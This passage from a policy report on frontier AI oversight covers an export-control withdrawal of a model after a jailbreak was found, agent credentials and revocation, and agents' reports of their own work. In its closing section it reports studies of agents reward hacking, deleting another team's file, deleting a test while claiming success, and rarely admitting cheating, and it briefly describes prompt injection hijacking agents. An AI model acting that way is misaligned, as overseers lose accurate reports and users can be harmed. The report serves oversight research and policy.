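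Developers and verifiers could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing beforehand what staff may discuss and how the verifier will protect that information. The law should forbid punishing staff for anything they say within those limits. SB 53 does not do this, and the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers the right to question employees without protecting the employees who answer. Amodei has also promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. It is harder for a company to hide information from people who work there every day than from visitors, though those people may also grow friendlier with the staff they are supposed to check.

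### Are there enough auditors?

A shortage of assessors was one reason the Pentagon's plan to check its suppliers failed, and Brundage and colleagues list the rapid growth of auditing capacity among their most urgent problems. But auditing the largest AI developers would take far fewer people than the Pentagon's plan needed. If ten companies each needed 20 auditors all year, an invented but fairly generous figure, the total would be 200. The Pentagon had three times as many certified assessors, but they had to cover about 80,000 companies.

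Money is not the obstacle either. A developer that just meets the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI. An audit costing $5 million a year would add 0.15% to that.

Finding qualified verifiers is the harder problem. The people who can tell whether a model is hiding an ability mostly work for the developers, or could earn more there. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. For example, barring former employees from auditing their old company for two years excludes some of the people who know best where to look. A regulator could let them advise on which tests to run and have someone who never worked at the company judge the results.

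The FRONTIER Act deals with the scarcity of verifiers by letting them subcontract specialised work and by delaying the duty to hire one. The largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to take on a client. This avoids the Pentagon's problem. But the bill sets no date for that first licence, so a department that was slow or preferred not to regulate could postpone verification indefinitely. Congress should set a date after which government evaluators do the work if no private verifier is ready.

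## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5, three days after its release. The model returned 19 days later with a new filter. This was a case of presume-then-revoke applied to a frontier model that people were already using. About six weeks after the withdrawal, sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous AI model.

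### What Anthropic had claimed, and who objected

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations and passed requests that touched on hacking or dangerous biology to a weaker model.

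Anthropic made a fairly modest claim about these safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says they greatly reduce misuse and work better than those of any earlier model. It also says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. The company expected people to find narrower jailbreaks, and probably a universal one eventually. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) put it more strongly, describing safeguards that "prevent" everyday coders from using the model to hack infrastructure. One successful bypass would refute the claim Axios reported but would be consistent with Anthropic's.

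Outsiders had also checked part of the claim before release. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers took part in thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* cites an unnamed source who said the US government had approved the launch.

The challenge came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to help with some computer-security work it should have refused. Amazon was an unusually good challenger because it had the expertise to test the model and a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

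Nobody disputes that the bypass existed, but there was disagreement about how much it mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that it exposed only routine defensive work. When the company tested whether other models could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report, every model it tried could, including several weaker ones. That is strong evidence if the tests were fair, but Anthropic ran them itself while its product was off the market.

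The government still had some reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and Fable is the same model with filters. A small hole in the filters is a good reason to look for a larger one, though it doesn't show that one exists.

### From release to shutdown and back

| Date (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
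| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials tell Anthropic to withdraw the models, according to press reports |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives Lutnick's letter |
| 12 June, evening | Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

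Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter did not mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic's own statements don't confirm several reports that it had 90 minutes to comply. Its 12 June statement gives the time the letter arrived but no deadline, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order "took effect immediately". There was therefore no formal notice period, though officials had reportedly called more than four hours earlier. Anthropic completed the shutdown that evening, less than seven hours after the letter arrived.

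The revocation lag, from release to shutdown, was about three days, far shorter than the lags for General Motors' ignition switches and MORSECORP's security score. It was also well under the point, at about 20 days, where accepting first stopped being cheaper than verifying first in the first section's billion-dollar example.

However, an oversight body shouldn't plan on three days. Detection was quick because a large, expert company happened to look early and told the government what it found. A criminal who discovered the same bypass would have kept quiet. Anthropic had partly prepared for this by keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, which helps it investigate misuse afterward.

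Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use Anthropic's other models. Those who lost Mythos 5 had fewer substitutes. They included the National Security Agency, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. CEPA, a think tank, objected that an order meant to stop cyberattacks had hurt the people defending against them.

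### When a suspension is worth its cost

Suppose a suspension costs customers W a day, whether or not the challenger is right. If the challenger is right, it also prevents expected harm of D a day. An official who thinks the challenger has a probability r of being right should suspend the model if

r > W/D

With invented values of $10 million for W and $100 million for D, a 10% chance is enough to justify a suspension. On the afternoon of 12 June, an official with a worrying report from Amazon could reasonably have put r above 10%. Once Anthropic had shown that weaker models could do the same things, r should have fallen a lot. Thin evidence can therefore justify a quick suspension, but only if officials review better evidence within days and restore the service if that evidence supports the developer.

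Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that an emergency order should require a written finding, reach congressional committees within 48 hours and expire after 30 days unless officials renew it with new evidence. Requiring a written finding is a good idea, but this one would have to show "broad, ongoing harm", so officials would have to wait for the damage to begin. The 30-day limit is too long. It would not have shortened the controls on Fable, which lasted 18 days. A one-week limit would have made the department defend its evidence while the model was still off.

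### What changed before Fable came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the old safeguards, which its order had treated as inadequate.

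For Mythos 5, the department says it examined "diversion risks", roughly the danger that the model would reach the wrong users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the 26 June letter in which Lutnick found the safeguards appropriate.

Anthropic published four commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
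- to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the fixes
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry

According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls also recorded promises to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. Little of this concerns the bypass that prompted the order. Because the suspension was open-ended, officials could use it to bargain for other things they wanted. The two sides negotiated in private, so the next developer can't tell what it would have to do to get a suspension lifted.

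Anthropic is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. A scale like this would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June. But developers benefit from a lenient scale, so the government should decide for itself what score justifies a suspension.

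### An export law used to recall a model

No statute provided for recalling an AI model, so the department sent an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

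Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia. Neither fits the letter easily. The second provision is about particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person.

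It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the law already covered it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user receives only the model's replies, not its weights.

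The department's best answer is probably that a foreign rival could collect huge numbers of the models' replies and train its own model on them, a danger Anthropic has warned about. The essay counters that the rules don't treat giving a foreign national a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from the program. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the department and suggests that some replies could be controlled technology if they contained information needed for cyberattacks. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole rather than particular kinds of reply.

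No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A short suspension can end before a judge rules on it, so the government can use the same doubtful legal theory again.

### The executive order of 2 June

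Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a much gentler order. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the NSA would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models to designate as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that the section on this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing.

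Officials finished the framework in early August. The threshold for covered models is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the rest. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

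That description is largely right. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026). After talks with officials, OpenAI had already limited the initial release of three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, while saying that it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. The threat of revocation had turned an optional check into something close to verify-before-grant. But outsiders don't know what the check involves, so customers learn little from knowing that a model passed it.

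### The argument for mandatory vetting

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that the order against Fable was not based on any systematic evaluation. The administration never explained why it lifted the controls or what had made the model safe. Sexton also asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton describes as similarly capable, the same way, or whether they were punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon.

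The suspicion is understandable, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is weaker than it looks, because Sexton's source compares the two models as coding tools. Anthropic's tests show that GPT-5.5 could match what Fable did in Amazon's report, but they don't show that it could match the unfiltered model. A regulator could fairly treat Fable more strictly for that reason if it stated the reason and applied the same rule to everyone.

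Sexton wants Congress to go further than the FRONTIER Act and require a review of every frontier model before release, with the power to block those that fail. Sexton says either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could do the reviews, and that in both cases CAISI's budget should rise from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. Sexton concedes that agencies can be slow and that a president could abuse a formal power to block releases.

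Mandatory vetting might not have prevented the events of June. Government testers had already examined Fable's safeguards, and Amazon still reported a bypass. Sexton allows for this by asking for continuous evaluation after release. A statute would have helped most on 12 June, by giving officials a published standard to compare Amazon's report with.

The government gave several reasons for acting. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A White House official called export controls "a last resort", according to the Atlantic Council. Another said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. That reason would apply even if all of Anthropic's claims were true. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on a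 risk evaluation, not a phone call, and that such letters did not need review by other agencies. The department has not published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot judge whether it supported a worldwide shutdown.

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, developers could hardly release anything, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. It also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair and clear statutory process based on technical facts. Anthropic benefits from the first argument. The second is more credible because the company's chief executive had called for a power to block models days before the order arrived.

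### Why the switch worked

Anthropic could obey within hours because it hosted Fable itself. If the model's weights had been public, Anthropic could not have stopped others from running it.

The withdrawal was fast but crude. The order caused problems even for customers that Anthropic knew well, such as American companies defending critical infrastructure, because their staff might include foreign nationals. Lutnick's second letter exempted the foreign employees of approved organisations and of Anthropic itself. If the first letter had done the same, those organisations need not have lost Mythos 5 for two weeks.

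## Agent credentials and how fast they can be revoked

Anthropic cut off every Fable 5 customer in June 2026 because it could not quickly tell which of them the government's order covered. A platform can revoke access much more precisely if each request includes proof of who is behind it. This proof is needed even more with AI agents, because a shop that receives an order from a program cannot see who wants the goods or which company runs the program.

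An agent credential is a machine-readable statement of who an AI agent acts for and what it may do. It carries a digital signature, which is a number that the signer computes from the statement and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, so a platform can check millions of credentials a day.

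### One purchase, from issue to revocation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that let an outside service confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The person grants this permission through delegation, which gives the agent limited authority to act on their behalf. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another.

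Suppose Ana wants an agent to buy her a plane ticket for up to $500. She could paste her credit card number into the chat and ask the agent to stay within the budget, but then her money would be safe only as long as the agent obeyed. With a credential, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. Ana logs in to an identity provider, a company that vouches for her account, and registers the agent there. The provider issues one signed statement about Ana and another about the agent, which can name the company that runs it.
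2. Ana signs a delegation that refers to both statements. It lets the agent buy one ticket for at most $500 and expires at midnight.
3. The agent presents all three documents to the airline's website along with its order.
4. The website checks the signatures, the expiry time and Ana's limits. It also asks the provider whether Ana has revoked the delegation.
5. If the agent starts ordering things Ana didn't ask for, she revokes the delegation. Any website that checks its status after that should refuse the agent's orders.

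Ana's limit can still fail if the agent takes the same delegation to ten airlines at once. Each airline sees a valid order for one ticket, and Ana could owe $5,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that prevents this by reserving the amount against an overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. However, a central record has to respond before every purchase, so no one can buy anything while it is down.

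### What a valid credential leaves open

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a verifiable credential from an accurate one. A credential is verifiable if the recipient can tell that nobody forged it, altered it after it was issued, or attached a real one to a different agent. A verifiable credential can still be wrong if the issuer made a mistake. For example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, the document that describes the model and its safety testing. A credential that linked to the card would have been verifiable but out of date.

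| Claim | What supports it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This company runs the agent | the issuer's signature | the issuer checked carelessly, or an intruder used its key |
| The agent acts for Ana | Ana's signature | a thief has taken over Ana's account |
| The agent may spend $500 | Ana's signature | a website ignores the limit, or the agent uses it twice |
| The agent will behave well | nothing in the credential | a web page tricks the agent a minute after issue |

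The trick in the last row is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The hijacked agent still holds a valid credential and can spend Ana's money within her limits. The credential also doesn't guarantee that the agent's later account of its work is true.

A credential tells people whom to contact when an agent misbehaves. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that malfunctions and floods several forums with spam. Each forum can block the agent but cannot stop it from moving on to others. If the agent carries the same identifier everywhere, the forums can all report it to the company that runs it, which can shut it down. This works less well against someone determined to cheat, because people can lend credentials or pass on what an agent has bought, much as adults buy alcohol for minors.

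### DigiNotar's rogue certificates

Agent credentials have little track record, but websites have used something very similar since the 1990s. A website certificate is a signed statement that links the site's name to its public key, so that a browser can tell the real site from an impostor. Before issuing one, a company called a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain (the site's address), typically by asking the applicant to post a particular piece of data there. The check covers only control of the domain, so a fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's address can pass without lying.

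Any certificate authority can issue a certificate for any website, so every website's security depends on the least secure authority. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority, and issued certificates for other organisations' sites, including Google's. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the official investigation by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the break-in.

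| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder enters DigiNotar's outer network |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first rogue certificate |
| 19 July | A routine test exposes the break-in, and DigiNotar revokes the rogue certificates it knows about |
| 4 August | Someone starts using a rogue Google certificate to intercept traffic in Iran on a large scale |
| 28 August | A Gmail user posts a browser warning on a Google forum |
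| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates. The attack on Google's users reached about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all of them in Iran, though the address count is only a rough guide to the number of people affected.

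The revocation lag was 50 days, counted from the first rogue certificate. Only the last day or so came after the warning on the forum, so detection took up nearly all of the lag. DigiNotar had known about the break-in for almost six weeks when the warning appeared, but had missed the most important certificate. The intruder had deleted or altered records on the servers that issued certificates, so DigiNotar could not rely on those records to show what was missing. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, adds that an independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year.

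The warning appeared because Google's Chrome browser ran an extra check on certificates for Google's sites. As with Amazon and Fable, the challenge came from a large company unusually well placed to notice. If the intruder had forged a certificate for a small Iranian newspaper, the newspaper would not have had this protection.

Many of the victims' browsers checked with DigiNotar whether the Google certificate was still valid, and DigiNotar's status service returned "good" more than 650,000 times. It followed the standard practice of the time, which was to return "good" for any certificate not on the revocation list, including certificates that the authority had no record of issuing. On 1 September DigiNotar switched to approving only the certificates it knew to be valid. Issuers of agent credentials should do the same from the start, since they can easily keep a list of the credentials they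 have issued.

### Browsers that did not check

Revocation also fails if nobody checks whether a credential has been revoked. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) examined about 5 million valid certificates from scans of the whole internet. By March 2015, site owners had revoked more than 8% of the certificates that had not yet expired. Most of these revocations followed Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 that could expose a website's secret key. The figure was above 1% even before Heartbleed, so site owners routinely needed to revoke certificates.

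Liu and colleagues then tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. With default settings, none of them both checked every certificate properly for revocation and refused to connect when it couldn't get an answer. No mobile browser checked at all. Chrome also used a short list of revoked certificates that Google sent out in advance, but this list contained only 0.35% of the revocations the researchers found.

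Browser makers had understandable reasons for not always checking whether a certificate had been revoked. Checking slowed down every visit, and a browser might have to download a list of revoked certificates as large as 76 megabytes. Most lists expired within 24 hours, so the browser would soon have to download a new one. When the service that reports a certificate's status did not respond, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway, because users would blame a browser that refused to open a page. An attacker on the same wireless network could therefore defeat the check by blocking the browser's request to that service.

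Site owners also excused not revoking certificates by saying that browsers rarely checked for revocations, while browser makers argued that they had no need to check because owners rarely revoked any.

Shops that deal with agents have a stronger reason to check for revocation than browser makers had, because browser makers didn't bear the loss when their users fell victim to a revoked certificate. A shop can wait a quarter of a second before it ships a television, and it may lose the television if it doesn't check. The law may also give shops a reason to check. South and colleagues point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. If two parties agree on a security procedure and one ignores it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught. If Ana and the airline had agreed that the airline would check for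 revocation, and it hadn't, the airline might have to bear the loss.

### Public logs and shorter lifetimes

After DigiNotar, the web's engineers mostly worked around revocation instead of repairing it. Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates as authorities issue them. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack proof that a log has accepted them. An intruder who forges a certificate for a bank must either put it in a public log, where the bank can find it, or leave it out and have Chrome reject it. The logs would probably have exposed the false Google certificate weeks earlier. However, they don't revoke certificates, and they do little for a site owner who never checks them.

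Public logs would suit only some agent credentials. Logging the organisations that run agents, and the keys they sign with, would expose an impostor who claimed to be a well-known company while revealing little private information. But if every delegation were logged, anyone could see which people send agents to which shops, clinics or banks.

The other remedy is to make certificates expire sooner. In April 2025, certificate authorities and browser makers voted to reduce the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 in three steps. The dates below come from PostQuantum's *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). The last column assumes that a thief steals the certificate's secret key at a random point in the certificate's lifetime.

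| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Average time the thief can use it, without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) calls relying solely on revocation "untenable". Certificate authorities already had to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances but often failed to, and the services for checking whether a certificate had been revoked were slow and unreliable. Expiry doesn't depend on any message, because every browser can compare a date with its clock. By 2029, authorities will also have to recheck who controls a domain if the last check is more than 10 days old, since domains change hands.

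All four browser makers that voted were in favour, as were 25 certificate authorities, while five authorities abstained. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* reports that one of the five, TWCA, thought the last step, from 100 to 47 days, was too drastic. TWCA argued that nobody could show how much risk remained at 100 days, and that owners who failed to automate renewal might give up encryption. TWCA has a point about diminishing returns, since the first step cuts the average exposure by 99 days and the last by only about 26. But an owner who has automated renewal every 100 days can renew every 47 with little extra work.

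Even a 47-day certificate lasts too long to stop an attack in progress. If issued on 10 July 2011, it would have expired on 26 August, more than three weeks after the mass interception began and only three days before DigiNotar revoked the actual certificate. An agent that can place orders all day needs a credential that expires within minutes.

### Counting the requests that get through

If an agent makes r requests a second, somebody notices its misuse after d seconds, and websites go on accepting its credential for another w seconds, the number of improper requests is

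N = r(d + w)

If the agent makes 2 requests a second and its owner notices the misuse after 10 minutes, it has already made 1,200 requests. How many more it makes depends on how websites learn that the credential is no longer valid.

| How websites learn | Most requests after detection | Most requests in total |
|---|---|---|
| They download a revocation list once a day | 172,800 | 174,000 |
| They download a list once an hour | 7,200 | 8,400 |
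| The credential expires every 5 minutes and the issuer stops renewing it | 600 | 1,800 |
| They ask the issuer about every request | almost none | about 1,200 |

Replacing the daily list with five-minute credentials prevents up to 99% of the requests. Shortening the expiry time further prevents few additional requests. Noticing the misuse in five minutes instead of ten would prevent another 600 requests, as many as cutting the expiry time from five minutes to zero. None of the four methods affects the 1,200 requests made before detection.

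Credential expiry hardly matters when detection is slow. If an agent's misuse went unnoticed for 50 days, as long as the lag at DigiNotar, the agent would make 8.64 million requests in that time at two per second. Short-lived credentials are also useless against an intruder who controls the issuer and can keep renewing them.

Frequent renewal also has drawbacks. If a million agents renew every five minutes, the issuer has to handle about 3,300 renewals a second, and an outage of more than five minutes would stop all of them. A sensible platform would therefore base a credential's lifetime on what it allows the agent to do. An agent that only reads public web pages could use a credential that lasts all day, while one that sends money could need a new single-use credential for each payment.

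The platform can also lower r. Few people need an agent that can make two purchases a second. If the platform allowed one purchase a minute, the agent could make only 10 before its owner noticed and at most 5 more before the credential expired.

### Where the standards stand in December 2026

Most of the technical parts exist, but the standards bodies have not agreed on how to combine them for agents that deal with strangers.

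NIST, the US standards agency, is still at an early stage in its work on agent identity. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST plans to adapt existing standards such as OAuth and OpenID Connect, and to let investigators trace an agent's actions to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. It received more than 600 formal responses. The abstract of a November talk by a NIST staff member, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still described the project to demonstrate the technology as "planned". In related work, NIST (2026) published final guidelines in September on protecting access tokens, the temporary digital passes that programs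 use to reach online services, from theft and misuse. The guidelines cover how organisations issue, verify and revoke tokens. Agents will need these tokens too, but the guidelines are mainly for federal agencies and cloud providers.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published a white paper on agents in October 2025. The foundation considers existing frameworks good enough for agents that work within one organisation or help users reach their own data, according to its *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*. It is less confident about agents that create or instruct other agents. If Ana's travel agent uses a second agent to compare hotels, the hotel's website must be able to check whether, and how far, Ana's permission extends to the second agent. The foundation's community group on AI will not write formal standards, according to Biometric Update's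 *OpenID forms group to address silos between ID and identity communities*, but it identifies gaps for others to fill.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) completed version 2.0 of Verifiable Credentials, a general-purpose format for signed claims, in May 2025. Anyone can use it to sign claims about a person, a company or an agent, and the holder can present them without going through a central provider. South and colleagues suggest using it alongside OpenID Connect, which has well-tested methods of renewing and revoking credentials. The W3C format would need more work before it could be used to renew and revoke credentials on a large scale.

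Payment companies have moved faster because they have an immediate use for agent credentials. *Provable Authority* describes three schemes:

- Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates from the buyer. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the purchase, so nobody can change the price or the goods without invalidating the signature.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, standardises how agents check out.
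- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant confirm an agent's identity.

These schemes cover different parts of a purchase, and a merchant may end up supporting all three. Researchers have also proposed changing Google's protocol so that each mandate works only once, because a mandate sent twice could otherwise lead to two payments.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed AI agents in several sessions at its recent San Francisco meeting. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) found that much of the discussion concerned old problems of identity and delegation, now at greater speed and scale. Vendors sometimes cite IETF drafts as if they were standards, so buyers should check a draft's status. For example, *OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents* (Sharif,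 2026) proposes a standard way to describe an agent's owner, abilities and "trust posture", but it is one person's draft and expires in February 2027 unless renewed.

Governments have the same problem with their own agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

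An oversight body that wants to act before the standards settle could specify what credentials must achieve instead of their format. It could require every agent that spends money to carry a signed statement of who runs it and whom it acts for, with a short expiry time and a working way to revoke it. It should also limit what each issuer may vouch for. On the web, a certificate authority can be restricted to certain domains, but Liu and colleagues found that authorities rarely used this restriction and few browsers supported it. That is why a break-in at a Dutch company could endanger Google's users in Iran. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists avoiding the known problems of certificate authorities as an open research question. A partial answer is to let a bank vouch only for its own customers' agents.

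### Privacy and gatekeeping

Flanagan asks why we want to identify agents at all, and how doing so affects the people they act for. If an agent uses the same identifier to book a user's travel, order their medicine and answer their letters, it leaves a detailed record of their life. South and colleagues acknowledge that an identity provider in their design could track an agent across services. Chan and colleagues add that a government could force the company that runs an agent to reveal its user, and that the times of the agent's activity might be enough to identify them.

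With the selective disclosure that Verifiable Credentials allow, Ana's agent could prove that it may spend $500 without giving her name. The provider could also give the agent a different pseudonym for each website, so that shops could not combine their records.

These measures protect Ana from shops better than from her identity provider. Each time a website checks with the provider that a credential is still valid, the provider learns which website the agent is using. Browsers that check website certificates reveal their users' browsing to certificate authorities in the same way. Credentials that expire within minutes reduce this problem because websites no longer need to check with the provider, which sees only that the agent is active.

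Pseudonyms weaken one of the main benefits of identification. If a malfunctioning agent has a different name on every forum, the forums' operators can't tell that their complaints are about the same agent. The provider would have to connect the reports, and would need clear rules on when it may do so and when it may reveal the user's identity to the police.

The gatekeeping objection is that credentials give power to whoever issues them. Websites that accept only credentials from a few big providers would shut out someone who runs an agent on a home computer, with no large company to vouch for it. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a service that issues website certificates automatically. This would work for simple facts, such as control of an internet address, but no automatic service can certify to a bank that an agent is safe.

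Websites might also use the information in credentials to rank people. If agents from one neighbourhood were involved in more fraud, shops could refuse the agents of honest residents too. Chan and colleagues accept that this would be unjust even if the link to fraud was real.

They therefore recommend limited experiments rather than a universal requirement. Credentials make most sense when an agent makes large payments or contacts people, and websites should still admit agents without them, perhaps at a slower rate. This is a good compromise for most services, because an anonymous agent limited to one request a minute can do little damage before somebody notices. But the limit fails if one person can start ten thousand anonymous agents, so the website would also need to cap the total number of requests from anonymous agents. On a busy day, that cap would also slow down honest anonymous users.

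## AI agents' reports of their own work

A valid credential shows whom an agent acts for, but not whether it did the job. When Ana's agent says that it compared every airline and bought the cheapest suitable ticket, it is attesting to its own work. So is a coding agent that reports that all tests pass. People accept many such reports without reading the logs, because an agent that someone has to watch saves little time. Whether accepting them is reasonable depends largely on how often agents take shortcuts and whether they admit it.

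### How often agents cheat

The security start-up Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test for reward hacking, or passing a task's check without doing the task properly. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

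The choice of model clearly matters, but the ranking of the best models is less certain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

These rates describe what agents did, not whether they reported it truthfully. An agent can cheat and admit it, or work honestly and still exaggerate its success. The closest figure for false reports in real use comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce of 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions. One agent that had to update a set of tests could not convert one of them, deleted it, and then told the user, with a green tick, that it had converted the tests.

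Asking an agent about its own conduct is a weak check. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking tasks with written rules and used another AI model to check the full record of each attempt for violations. AISI treats its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. All five models cheated, and when AISI asked them about it afterwards, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

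Suppose a cheating agent confesses half the time, which is slightly generous, and an honest agent never confesses. If 4.1% of agents cheat, an agent that denies cheating has about a 2.1% chance of having cheated. If 62.8% cheat, that chance is 46%. Asking takes almost no effort and a confession is useful, but a denial is little reason to skip the check.

### A penalty that changed the words

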